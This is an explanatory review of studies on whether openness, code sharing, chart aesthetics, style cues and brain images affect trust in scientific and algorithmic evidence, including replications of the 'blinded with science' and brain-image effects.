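These answers may exaggerate the effect of openness, since few people would tell an interviewer that they don't care about it. Rosman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 588 other people, who read four fictional abstracts that varied in whether the scientists had used open practices and whether the funding was public or private. There was some evidence that openness raised trust, but the results were less consistent than in the survey. *The societal impact of Open Science*, a review of the field, describes the experiment's effects on trust as inconclusive. Open practices also did not offset the potential harm to trust from private funding.

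ZBW takes the experiment to mean that openness can raise trust if someone explains what it involves. *Trust in (open) science* (2025), a conference talk, likewise suggests that open practices may have failed to raise trust in particular studies because people knew too little about those practices.

Three preregistered experiments by Song and colleagues found clearer benefits. Both academics and the general public rated open studies and researchers as more reliable (cited in Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*). So openness sometimes raises trust, but how much depends on the audience and on how the experimenter presents it.

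Wiechert and colleagues' own experiment is more useful for judging whether such trust is sensible, because it also varied the quality of the evidence. Participants read fictional legal cases, each with a summary of research on false memories. The summary described a study of about 10 or about 1,000 people, and either said that the study was preregistered or did not mention preregistration. (Preregistering a study means publishing the plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to change the analysis afterwards to get a better result.) About 90 people with doctorates and 90 without rated their confidence in the findings and the suspect's guilt, each on a 100-point scale.

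Both groups had more confidence in the larger studies, but preregistration did not affect either group's confidence. Sample size is strong evidence of reliability, while Wiechert and colleagues note that preregistered psychology studies have not necessarily replicated better than others. Participants may therefore have been right to ignore preregistration, at least without seeing how detailed the plan was. As in other cases, the difference in ratings did not extend to decisions. Neither sample size nor preregistration changed participants' judgements of guilt, even though the summaries always pointed towards the suspect's innocence.

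### Open algorithms in government

Nobody seems to have described the same explanation tool as open source to some users and proprietary to others. The closest experiments concern algorithms that help governments make decisions about citizens. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested how making an algorithm accessible and explaining its decision affected trust in two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations had a larger effect than access did, but the effects were not consistent across the scenarios.

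Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again raised trust, but so did access, and transparency mattered more when officials had more discretion. In *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*, Li and Sun (2025) ran two survey experiments and found that accountability influenced trust in both the algorithm and the officials more than access did.

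People affected by a decision may reasonably care more about the reasons for it and who answers for mistakes than about code they could not read. Data scientists are better able to use public code, so its availability could matter more to them. But if the first finding carries over, a tool's plots will affect their trust more than whether its code is open.

### How often public code works

The Harvard Dataverse is an online repository where researchers deposit the data and code behind their articles. In a test published in 2022, researchers collected more than 9,000 code files from it, all written in the statistical language R, and tried to run them on a fresh system. They allowed each file up to an hour and counted it as a success if it ran in any of three versions of R.

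They then tried again after a program cleaned the code by removing references to folders on the original researcher's computer, standardising the text encoding and installing missing packages.

| | As deposited | After cleaning | Both runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without error | 952 | 1,472 | 1,581 |
| Stopped with an error | 2,878 | 2,223 | 1,238 |
| Ran out of time | 3,829 | 3,719 | 5,790 |
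| Success rate, excluding time-outs | 25% | 40% | 56% |

Cleaning raised the success rate from 25% to 40%. The 56% in the last column overstates the gain from combining the runs, which added only 109 successes. The rate rose mainly because many files moved from "error" to "ran out of time", and the calculation leaves out files that ran out of time. The published abstract gives 56% as the share that failed after cleaning, but the counts give 60%. About half the files timed out in each separate run, so the true success rate could be much higher or lower.

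Many failures had mundane causes. For example, a script that relies on a folder on someone else's laptop will stop, even if its statistics are correct. A script that runs without error may also still give a wrong result. The researchers checked three of the 127 deposits in which every file had run. In one, the new output closely matched the old apart from some decimal digits. The researchers could compare less in the other two, partly because the test system could not display or save plots.

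Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026), in *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, requested code from 1,206 researchers who had published articles using the European Social Survey, and 35% shared it. They then tried to reproduce 699 results from 100 of these articles. They obtained the same numbers for 51% and different numbers for 26%, though the differences were usually minor. Attempts to reproduce the other 23% failed. In earlier audits that had all the code and data, the median success rate was 56%.

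Both tests probably understate the reliability of a package such as SHAP. A researcher often writes a script for a single article and may never run it on another computer. Many people run SHAP on many systems and would notice if it kept crashing. The Dataverse researchers also found no use of R's standard packages for testing code.

These success rates don't show whether openness is a valid cue to quality, because outsiders cannot run comparable private code to find its success rate. If 51% of results from shared code are reproducible, sharing is a useful sign of quality if the figure for private code would be 30%, but not if it would also be 51%. Even then, sharing would help people who want to check the results.

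### When the code runs but the explanation is wrong

Even a package that works as intended can produce a misleading explanation, because the user supplies the model, the data and the settings. In the invented risk model from earlier, SHAP gave a 25-year-old's age a value of +0.20, because the score fell by 0.02 for each year of age and the average defendant was 35.

Now suppose the user loads the wrong file, and SHAP compares the defendant with a set of juvenile cases whose average age is 17. The same defendant is now eight years older than average, so age takes 0.16 off the score. The code runs without errors in both cases and the arithmetic is right. But anyone who reads the second plot as a comparison with the average defendant will think that this person's youth counted in their favour.

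Reviewing SHAP's code won't reveal a mistake in a user's notebook. Other problems, such as the distortion from correlated features, come from the method itself and remain even when the code is correct.

### Why openness still deserves some credit

Public code lets outsiders look for faults, and they have found some. Krishna and colleagues could run six explanation methods on the same predictions and measure how often they conflicted. Anyone with a SHAP implementation can run it repeatedly on one prediction to see how much the sampling changes the explanation. Some weaknesses are visible from the published mathematics alone, but users need working software to find out how much those weaknesses matter for a particular model.

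Shared code also lets people trace a disagreement to its cause. Krähmer and colleagues point out that when someone tries to reproduce a result without the original code and gets a different number, nobody can tell whether the original was wrong or the two analysts made different choices. A user who gets a strange plot from a closed explanation tool faces the same problem.

Openness can therefore justify some trust even from users who never read the code. The package in the earlier example had a 50% chance of a serious fault. If half of all such public packages have had ten qualified readers and the other half none, a user who knows only that the code is public and that nobody has reported a fault should put the chance that it is sound at 56%. For a closed package that nobody outside has examined, the chance stays at 50%. The six-point gain is modest, and it assumes that readers report the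 faults they find.

Evidence from journals also suggests that checking matters more than availability. In the Dataverse test, code ran most often when it came from the journals with the strictest policies. One of these, the *American Journal of Political Science*, verifies that the code and data produce the reported results before it publishes an article. Another, *Political Analysis*, checks that the deposited material is complete. Strict journals may attract careful authors, as Krähmer and colleagues caution about earlier audits, so the checks may not fully explain the difference. Either way, a journal's strict policy is a useful sign for a reader deciding whether to trust the code.

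## Beautiful graphs and guesses about who made them

Users of an explanation tool see its plots, but few read its code. Most of the evidence on whether people trust attractive plots more is about ordinary data graphs, such as news charts and figures in scientific papers.

### Trust in real graphs

*Fooled by beautiful data* (Lin and Thornton, 2021) reports four studies of whether a graph's beauty affects how much people trust it. In three of them, Lin and Thornton showed people real graphs and asked how beautiful each one looked and how much they trusted it. According to *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, a summary in the newsletter Notes on Persuasion, they used 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news reports and 439 from social media. In all three sets, the more beautiful people found a graph, the more they trusted it. Lin and Thornton describe the effects as large and consistent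 across topics from entertainment to science. People liked vibrant colours best, and graphs in black, white and red least.

These three studies can't show that beauty caused the trust. A careful analyst may also choose colours well, so the more beautiful graphs may have been better in other ways. A clear layout may make a graph seem both more attractive and more reliable. People may also find a graph more attractive because they already trust it, for instance if it supports their beliefs.

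More beautiful graphs got more comments on Reddit, and in journals they came from papers with more citations. Lin and Thornton take this as a sign that beauty biases what people pay attention to and endorse. But comments can be hostile, and a research group that can afford a designer may also do better research. If that explains the citations, a graph's beauty is some evidence of good research and deserves a little trust.

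Lin and Thornton found no such link for news graphs, but they had to estimate the impact of those graphs from social media reactions tracked by an outside app. They also had fewer graphs. A sample of 110 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26, while a sample of 439 has the same chance of detecting one of 0.13.

### Varying beauty and misleadingness separately

In the fourth study, Lin and Thornton varied how beautiful and how misleading a graph was. People trusted the same data more when the graph was more beautiful, but whether the graph was misleading had no detectable effect on their trust. This is the pattern described earlier as "blind to accuracy".

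Only this study supports a causal claim, because it changed the graphs' appearance while keeping the data the same. However, the redesign may also have made the graphs easier to read.

The result for misleading graphs is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on whether people could have noticed what was wrong. Suppose a bar chart compares values of 50 and 53, but its axis starts at 48. The second bar will be two and a half times as tall as the first, although its value is only 6% higher. Anyone who reads the axis can notice this. But if a graph shows a trend and leaves out ten earlier years that would contradict it, even an expert couldn't detect the omission from the graph alone, and so would have no reason to trust the graph less.

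To test whether people can see the faults in the graphs, researchers could show them to a separate group, warn the group that some are misleading and pay members for each misleading graph they identify. Lin and Thornton recommend teaching data literacy, which would help only with faults that people can see.

The comparison between beauty and accuracy also depends on how large each change was. A striking redesign combined with a mild distortion would make looks seem more important than accuracy, while a slight redesign combined with a severe distortion could do the opposite. The experiment therefore shows that beauty can raise trust without any improvement in the data, but it doesn't show that people generally care more about beauty than accuracy.

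Lin and Thornton also asked why beauty raised trust. According to Notes on Persuasion, people rated the makers of more beautiful graphs as more competent, and beauty had no significant remaining effect on trust once the analysis controlled for these ratings. People may therefore trust the data in a beautiful graph because they think its maker is competent. But the statistics would look much the same if a good general impression of the graph raised the ratings of both competence and trust.

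### Guessing the maker from the style

In *Visualization Vibes*, MIT researchers Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied people's guesses about who made a chart directly, by interviewing 15 users of the social media platform Tumblr about a series of charts. They altered the wording on some charts so that nobody could tell what the data were about.

The interviewees still had a lot to say about who had made the charts. One thought a bureaucrat had produced a chart with "Hardcore Microsoft Office vibes". Another attributed a chart to a right-wing man, probably a Texas Republican legislator. A third called the maker of one chart naive for seeming not to know that a different presentation could change the story. This apparent incompetence made the interviewee think better of the maker's intentions, contrary to what Lin and Thornton's explanation would predict.

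The researchers chose Tumblr users because they share a culture that one researcher knew well, not because they represent the public. In *Quantifying Visualization Vibes*, Fox, Morgenstern and colleagues (2025) then surveyed 78 Tumblr users and 240 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents saw five charts, again with the wording obscured, and imagined coming across them while scrolling through a social media feed. They rated how beautiful each chart was and how trustworthy and skilled in data analysis its maker seemed. They also rated whether the maker shared their values and whether the maker wanted to inform or persuade.

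Beauty alone explained 12% of the variance in trust. A model that also included the maker's apparent intention, values and skill explained 51%. In that model, intention contributed 38% and beauty 13%, which correspond to correlations with trust of roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

The 38% and 13% appear to be "inclusive" figures, which count everything a factor explains, including what it shares with other factors. They are not separate portions of the total, even though they add up to 51%. Values and skill also predicted trust, so they must overlap with intention or beauty.

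The comparison between intention and beauty also somewhat favors intention. Respondents could not read the charts, so they were rating their trust in the maker rather than in the data. Asking whether someone wants to inform or persuade is close to asking whether they are trustworthy, while asking about beauty is asking about the chart itself. Answers about intention and trust would therefore agree closely even if intention had little influence on trust in a readable graph. The researchers also did not vary the maker's intention, so people may have assumed good intentions because they already trusted the maker.

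### When polish looks like advertising

Some of Fox and colleagues' respondents thought a chart was so well designed that it must be an advertisement. One thought such a chart was "trying to sell me something" and would have scrolled past it. Others described bland charts in a word processor's default style as "earnest" and "more objective".

Despite these reactions, people trusted the makers of attractive charts more on average. Beauty also had more effect when the maker seemed to want to persuade than when they seemed to want to inform. If people generally punished persuasive charts for being attractive, we would expect the opposite.

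But the model may underestimate how much polish lowers trust. If a slick design makes viewers trust a chart less because they suspect it is an advertisement, the model counts that loss as an effect of intention, not beauty. Measuring the full effect would require showing people a slick and a plain version of the same chart and recording both their suspicions and their trust.

An average can also hide a small number of suspicious viewers. Suppose 80% of people trust a polished chart half a point more than a plain one, while the other 20% trust it a full point less. Average trust would still rise by 0.2 points.

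### Restoring the wording

In a third survey, Fox and colleagues asked 40 people to rate five charts, first with the wording obscured and then with it visible. One was a colourful heatmap, a grid in which colours represent values. Many people first attributed it to a scientific or educational organisation. When they could read that it was about spices and came from a recipe website, they tended to attribute it to an individual woman. They judged her less professional at data analysis but more trustworthy, perhaps because the chart no longer seemed intended to persuade them of anything.

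Another chart was drawn over a US flag, and most people thought its maker was right-wing and wanted to persuade. When they learned that its text was about corruption in Donald Trump's first administration, they moved their estimate of the maker's politics sharply to the left. Their view of the maker's values also changed somewhat, but their other judgements changed little. They still thought the maker was combative, an impression that had come from the chart's style.

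In MIT's news article about the research, *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data*, the anthropologist Graham Jones defends guesses about who made a chart as "a feature, not a bug" of how people use signs. These guesses take cultural knowledge, and some must be accurate, because organisations often have a recognisable style. But the surveys did not measure how often people identified makers correctly (the cue validity of a chart's style), so they can't show whether the guesses are accurate often enough to justify the trust placed in them. The same article describes someone who dismissed a chart by a Pulitzer Prize-winning designer because its hand-drawn style suggested an attention-seeking Instagram influencer.

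### Cartoons, pictures and plain bars

In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested hand-drawn charts more systematically. In their first experiment, 148 people in the US compared plain bar charts with decorated versions of the same data. Some decorated charts were cartoons with hand-drawn bars and lettering, in the style of the data journalist Mona Chalabi. Others used pictures of real objects as bars. Participants rated how credible they found each chart's message on a scale from 1 to 7.

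| Style | Average credibility | Difference from plain (Cohen's d, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.04 | |
| Image-style | 4.88 | −0.1 |
| Cartoon-style | 3.76 | −1.0 |

The values of d are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The cartoon style had a large negative effect, and people strongly preferred the plain chart when asked which they would use in a professional presentation. Reactions did not differ significantly between charts about politics and society and charts about health and sport.

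The cartoon charts differed from the plain ones in several ways, so Song and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effects of those differences. They asked 160 people to rank six versions of a chart by credibility for each of four topics. Some pairs of versions differed in only one feature.

| Change | Average effect on rank, out of six |
|---|---|
| Colour instead of greyscale | About 1 place higher |
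| Hand-drawn font instead of a common one | About 2.75 places lower |
| Cartoon-style bars instead of plain ones | About 1 place lower |
| Image-style bars instead of plain ones | Lower on most topics |

The font mattered most, although it doesn't affect whether the numbers are correct. Ranking probably exaggerated the font's effect, because participants saw all six versions together and had to put them in order. Someone who came across a single hand-drawn chart might not think about its font.

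Song and colleagues write in their abstract that image-style bars enhanced credibility, but later write that these bars were about as credible as plain ones. Their data suggest that image-style bars were slightly less credible in both experiments. The safest conclusion is that pictures of objects do little harm to a chart's credibility.

People's explanations also didn't always match their choices. Participants in the first experiment associated greyscale with science, but a different group in the second ranked coloured charts higher. This suggests that asking people which features they trust is a poor substitute for varying the features.

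One participant in the first experiment trusted an image-style chart because "Someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing". Some of the MIT respondents also noticed professional design but saw it as a reason for distrust. Spending money on design could mean that the maker takes the data seriously or has something to sell.

Song and colleagues think plain charts seem credible because people have seen the default fonts and colours of office software for decades and associate them with scientific detachment. If so, a plain chart has a style of its own, which makes it seem credible just as a cartoon's style makes it seem to lack credibility. But 22 of the 160 participants ranked plain charts as the least credible, so not everyone makes this association.

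Professional design can also affect how specialists judge the work behind a picture. *Proving the value of visual design in scientific communication* describes a study of graphical abstracts, the pictures that summarise scientific papers. Scientists thought papers with well-designed graphical abstracts were more interesting, more clearly written and more rigorous. A picture's design is weak evidence of an experiment's rigour, though these were first impressions that might change once a scientist read the methods.

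### Showing every observation

A graph can also appeal to people because it shows more of the data. *Insufficient Information To Assess Trustworthiness* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 162 people saw the same scientific result as a bar chart of averages and as a sina plot. A sina plot has one dot for every observation and spreads the dots wider where more of them have similar values.

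Participants trusted the sina plot more than the bar chart, with a Cohen's d of 0.66. Of the 162 participants, 70% favoured the sina plot, 17% favoured the bar chart and 13% rated them equally. When the researchers looked only at the first graph each person saw, d fell to 0.45. That is the better estimate for someone who sees a single graph, because people who saw both could notice what the bar chart left out. About 80 people saw each type first, so the true value could be from roughly 0.15 to 0.75.

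This preference is easier to justify than a preference for bright colours. Suppose two classes average 60 and 70 on a test. The two bars look the same whether every student scored within three marks of the class average or the scores ranged from 20 to 100. In the first case, every student in the stronger class did better than every student in the weaker one, but in the second, many students in the weaker class may have beaten students in the stronger one. A sina plot distinguishes these cases and can also show when a single extreme score has raised an average.

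Participants often complained that the bar chart gave them too little information to judge. But they trusted the sina plot by default, without a specific reason, more often than the bar chart, so the dots may have reassured some people who did not examine them. More detail makes a graph easier to check, and SHAP's dependence plots have this advantage over its bar plots. The dots in a sina plot can still come from a badly designed study or invented data.

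Showing more information does not always raise trust. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust, but new research shows it makes people* (2026) reports an experiment with US maps of subjects such as crime, housing and health. Some people saw ordinary, crisp maps, and others saw nearly identical ones that blurred the less reliable estimates. People consistently rated the blurred maps less trustworthy.

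The blurred maps showed their uncertainty, and lower trust is the right response to unreliable estimates. The crisp maps are more worrying because they hid the uncertainty and people trusted them more. The experiment can't show how much trust either kind of map deserved. If people rejected a whole blurred map, including its reliable estimates, they trusted it too little.

### Complexity and two kinds of trust

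Extra detail also makes a graph more complex. In *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort* (2026), Lin, Guan and colleagues tested 24 bar and area charts that ranged from black-and-white designs with little text to colourful ones with annotations and a linked map. (This is Kylie Lin, not the Chujun Lin who studied beauty.) The team labelled half of the charts as about COVID-19 and half as about penguins. Each of 759 people saw one chart, rated its complexity, and answered questions about what it showed, the effort it took and how much they trusted it.

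Unlike most researchers, they measured trust in the design and trust in the data separately. Trust in the design fell slightly as complexity rose, by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale between the simplest and most complex charts. Complexity explained only 1.3% of the variation in these ratings. Trust in the data had no detectable relationship with complexity, and because the study had 759 participants, any straight-line relationship is probably very weak.

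The difference depends partly on the questions. The researchers measured trust in the design by asking whether the chart was easy to understand and whether it was difficult to use. These items come from a tested questionnaire, but someone can find a chart easy to understand without believing it. The items about the data, such as "I trust this data", are closer to what most people mean by trust. The experiment therefore shows that people found complex charts slightly harder to use but believed the data just as much.

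The researchers also fitted curves to the results and concluded that trust in the design changes direction three times as complexity rises:

| Stage | Average complexity rating (0–100) | Trust in the design | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12–17 | Falls | Extra elements distract |
| 2 | 17–32 | Rises | Some effort engages the reader |
| 3 | 32–50 | Falls | The effort becomes overwhelming |
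| 4 | 50–55 | Rises | Readers give up and defer to the chart |

This curve fits significantly better than a straight line, but it explains only 2% of the variation. The researchers chose it after comparing curves of ten different degrees. The first and last stages cover only about five points of complexity each, and curves of this kind tend to bend at the ends, where little data constrains them. The researchers acknowledge that these ranges are narrow and that other kinds of chart need testing.

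The explanation of the fourth stage would matter most for explanation tools, because it suggests that people trust a chart more when it is too complicated to follow. The researchers propose that people blame themselves for not understanding the chart and assume that it is authoritative. But the kind of trust that rose was measured by asking whether the chart was easy to understand, and people who had given up on it should have answered no. The rise, if it is real, therefore doesn't support this explanation, and trust in the data did not rise.

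### Why the findings need not conflict

In Lin and Thornton's experiment, beauty raised trust, while some MIT respondents distrusted polish, Song and colleagues' participants preferred plain charts to cartoons, and the sina plot beat a simpler bar chart. These results don't contradict each other, because "appeal" is not a single quality. The researchers varied different qualities, and one change to a graph can improve some of them and worsen others.

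A chart can be attractive without looking professional. One of Song and colleagues' participants called a cartoon-style chart "cute, but too artsy to take seriously". In the same study, colour raised credibility, which fits the idea that beauty helps, but the hand-drawn font lowered it, which fits the idea that people look for signs of a professional maker. A study that changed colour and font together would find only their combined effect.

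Familiarity can also favour a less attractive graph. A default office chart is not especially attractive, but people know the style and associate it with ordinary, disinterested work. People trusted the sina plot more than the bar chart, even though it is probably less familiar to most of them, so showing individual observations can make up for a lack of familiarity. This kind of detail differs from complexity in general, because the dots in a sina plot are additional data, whereas the features that Lin, Guan and colleagues added were mostly colours, annotations and panels displaying the same data.

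The studies also differed in what they asked people to trust. The MIT respondents rated the makers of charts they could not read, Song and colleagues' participants rated a message, and Lin, Guan and colleagues asked separately about a design and its data. A viewer can sensibly think at the same time that a slick chart comes from a company with something to sell, is easy to use, and probably has correct figures.

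McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Trustworthy by Design*, asked 37 people what affected their trust in visualisations. Eleven mentioned aesthetics, and few considered it the most important factor. As with popularity, though, looks may have influenced people who never mentioned them. Participants cared most about whether they could understand the data and the message, and tended to trust familiar topics and chart types. McKinley and colleagues still advise designers to invest in aesthetics.

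Of these studies, only Lin and Thornton's experiment varied both how misleading a graph was and how it looked. The others can identify designs that gain or lose trust, but following their advice would make wrong graphs more convincing as well as right ones.

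## Trivial charts and brain images: two effects tested again

Lin and Thornton showed every participant a graph and tested how much its beauty mattered. Other psychologists have asked whether adding a picture makes a claim more believable, even when the picture only repeats information in the text. Two such effects became well known, one for a plain bar chart beside a claim about a drug and one for brain images beside science news. When other researchers repeated the experiments with far more people, the pictures made little difference to what readers believed. A related finding, that irrelevant neuroscience makes a written explanation more satisfying, has held up better.

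### A bar chart beside a drug claim

In *Blinded with Science* (2014), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University told 61 people about an imaginary new drug. According to Preston (2014), in *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, participants read that 87% of people without the drug caught a cold, compared with 47% of people who took it. Half of the participants also saw those two numbers as a bar chart. When asked whether the drug reduced illness, 68% of those who had only the text said yes, compared with 97% of those who also had the chart.

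These percentages represent 21 of 31 people and 28 of 29, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 to 47 points. The low figure is also stranger than the high one, because ten people said the drug did not reduce illness just after reading that it cut colds from 87% to 47%. A second question asked people to rate the drug's effectiveness from 1 to 9, and the chart group's ratings were only a little higher.

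Tal and Wansink ran a second experiment to test whether the chart worked simply by repeating the numbers. They told 56 students about a drug that cut illness from 83% to 63%, and gave the text-only group an extra sentence that repeated both figures. The chart group still believed in the drug more, especially those who said they believed in science.

A third experiment replaced the chart with a chemical formula, C21H29FO5. Readers who saw the formula expected the drug to work for almost six hours, while the other readers expected a little under four. Both groups read that the drug was based on carbon, oxygen, helium and fluorine, which contradicted the formula because H stands for hydrogen.

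Tal and Wansink concluded that charts and formulas persuade because people associate them with science. "Anything that looks scientific can make information you read a lot more convincing," Tal said in a Cornell press release carried by Newswise.

A 2018 note on Preston's article says that other researchers had failed to get the same results, and that journals had retracted or corrected many of Wansink's papers because of data problems. The note doesn't say this study was one of them, and Tal was the study's lead author. Wansink's record is a reason for caution, but the replications are better evidence about this effect.

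### Did the chart dazzle readers or inform them?

In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) proposed another explanation for the original result. Two displays can contain the same information but differ in how easily people can use it. For example, XLVII and 47 are the same number, but most people would rather do arithmetic with 47. The text in Tal and Wansink's first experiment spelled out every number in words, so a hurried reader might have missed how well the drug worked. The bar chart may have increased belief in the drug because it made the evidence easier to take in, not because it looked scientific.

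Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out in their second experiment. About half an hour after the students rated the drug, they had to recall the percentage by which it reduced illness, and the two groups did about equally well. Dragicevic and Jansen give several reasons why this doesn't settle the matter:

- The main text contained only three numbers, and the answer, twenty, was the only round one. A student could remember it without understanding it.
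- A fall from 83% to 63% is 20 percentage points, but it cuts the risk of illness by 24%. The question did not make clear which figure it wanted.
- Memory half an hour later may not reflect what the students understood when they rated the drug.
- With so few students, the chart could have changed the share of correct answers by anything from −17 to +30 points.

They wrote a test that required people to use the numbers. It asked readers to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. For the first drug, the answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11. They measured each reader's error as

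$$\text{error} = \left|\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\right|$$

where *p* is the reader's answer divided by 20 and *p\** is the true share, 0.54. An answer of 11 has an error of 0.04. A reader who took the 40-point drop to mean that the drug would spare 40% of the group would answer 12, an error of 0.24, and an answer of 5 has an error of 1.26.

The reader's belief in the drug came first and this test second, so the test could not have affected belief.

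### Four replications

Dragicevic and Jansen ran four experiments with 623 people in all. The first repeated Tal and Wansink's first experiment, and the other three repeated their second. Participants in the first three came from an international crowdsourcing site, and those in the fourth were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Tal and Wansink had used for their first experiment.

| Experiment | People | Illness without and with the drug | Belief in the drug with the chart | Error with the chart ÷ error without it (95% interval) |
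|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 87%, 47% | No detectable change | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164 | 83%, 63% | No detectable change | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176 | 83%, 63% | No detectable change | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160 | 83%, 63% | Lower | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

In the first experiment, 90% of people who saw only the text said the drug reduced illness, compared with 87% of people who saw the chart. That question was a poor test because the chart could have raised the figure by at most ten percentage points. Ratings on a nine-point scale had plenty of room to rise, but the chart did not raise them in any of the four experiments. Taking all four together, Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that the chart very likely reduced belief slightly.

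The gain in understanding was small and uncertain. Weighting the four ratios by their precision gives errors about 18% smaller with the chart (plausible range 1% to 31%). Most of the evidence comes from the first experiment, where the text-only group had to work from spelled-out numbers. Without that experiment, the estimate falls to about 12%, and the true effect could easily be zero.

People can understand the numbers better without believing in the drug more. In the first experiment, the average answer was about 9 out of 20 in both groups, but the chart group's answers clustered more closely around the right one. Some readers overestimated the drug and others underestimated it, so helping both would leave average belief unchanged.

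The replications found no gain in belief, so they can't show that better understanding caused the original result. The largest discrepancy was among people who saw no chart. In the second experiment they rated their belief at 6.5 out of 9, while Tal and Wansink's text-only group had averaged 4.7. Perhaps something in Tal and Wansink's sessions made their readers unusually doubtful. They ran both experiments as part of longer sessions and reported little about the instructions, so nobody can reproduce the setting exactly.

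Dragicevic and Jansen also had to change how participants entered their answers. In the second experiment, the answers formed two mirrored clusters, as if many people had entered the number who would stay well instead of the number who would get sick. For the third, they replaced the text box with a slider that turned figures red, and the mirrored pattern almost disappeared. A researcher who took the earlier answers at face value would have greatly underestimated how well people understood the drug.

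The fourth experiment tested whether charts sway people more if they believe in science. People who believed in science more also believed in the drug more, but this link was about as strong without the chart as with it. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why the chart lowered belief in this experiment. They wrote to ten people who had seen the chart and doubted the drug, but only three replied. They guess that a bar labelled "Control" reminded readers that the numbers came from a trial and might be unreliable.

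They suggest that if a chart in a future study increases persuasion much more than understanding, both measured in standard deviations, some of the persuasion probably comes from the chart's appearance. This rule depends on a good comprehension test. If many people misread the questions, their scattered answers will make any gain in understanding look small, and persuasion that came from the chart's information will seem to come from its appearance.

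A replication like this is not unusual. Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Replication Studies*, examined 86 replications in visualisation research and found that 48% agreed with the earlier result, 35% partly agreed and 17% did not. Twelve of the replications mainly aimed to check whether a reported finding was robust, and only three of those fully agreed with it. This may be partly because researchers are more likely to recheck results they already doubt. Teams with no author from the original study contradicted it in 23% of cases, compared with 4% for teams that shared an author, although the two kinds of team also tended to study different things.

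FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Dragicevic and Jansen's paper as the only attempt to repeat Tal and Wansink's study.

### Brain images beside science news

The worry about brain images is older. In this research, a brain image is a picture of a brain with the active areas in colour, based on a scan that measures changes in blood oxygen. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) had 156 undergraduates each read three fictional news articles about brain-scanning studies, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the result and one with only text.

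All three articles drew conclusions that did not follow from their evidence. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, but two activities can use the same brain region without one improving the other. Students rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense, and gave the highest ratings to articles with a brain image.

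The bar graph did not improve those ratings, which counts against the idea that any chart lends scientific authority. It did make the articles seem better written, with an average rating of 2.90 compared with 2.77 for text alone. The brain image had a similar effect, with an average of 2.92.

A brain image is also more complicated than a bar graph, so McCabe and Castel ran a second experiment with 128 students. Each student read one article with a brain image and another with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. Students again gave higher ratings to articles with the brain image. McCabe and Castel count this result as significant, but their test statistic (t = 1.85) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. The p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if one rules out in advance that the map could have done better.

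The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which contained no errors of reasoning. The 108 students who read it agreed more that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector when the article included a brain image, with an effect size of 0.40. The image did not affect whether they thought the title summarised the results well.

McCabe and Castel used only flawed articles in their first two experiments and only a sound one in the third. They found higher ratings with an image in both cases, but they could not compare how much an image helps good and bad reasoning because the articles and questions also changed.

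McCabe and Castel described their effects as "not large". Other writers were less careful, and one author in a medical journal called brain images "extremely misleading".

### Ten more experiments on one article

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, first tried to build on the brain-image effect but had trouble producing it. They then repeated the BBC experiment ten times, with 1,971 people, including high-school students, undergraduates, members of the public and Mechanical Turk workers. Alan Castel gave them the original materials. In five of the experiments, the article included experts' criticism of its claims, because the original data had shown a larger effect with criticism.

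Michael and colleagues pooled their results with the original ones and estimated that a brain image raises agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. McCabe and Castel's data alone had given an estimate of 0.26. The standard deviation of people's ratings was roughly 0.6 points, so the pooled estimate is a Cohen's d of about 0.1. The true effect could be very small or zero.

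The individual experiments show why pooling matters. Only one of the ten found a significant effect, a rise of 0.32 points, and it was the second smallest, with 68 people. Someone who had run only that experiment could have published it as confirmation of the brain-image effect. The two largest experiments, with 529 and 368 people, found a rise of 0.04 and a fall of 0.05.

The public may have become warier of neuroscience since the original study. Michael and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating another famous experiment, which presented the neuroscience in words.

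### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which merely restates the finding.

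For some readers, the explanation, whether good or bad, included a remark that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. The remark doesn't explain why the mistake happens, since every mental process involves some part of the brain. Weisberg and colleagues varied the quality of the explanation and the presence of the irrelevant brain-scan remark separately, which neither Tal and Wansink nor McCabe and Castel had done.

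The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding an irrelevant remark about neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. The experts liked the good explanations less when the remark was added.

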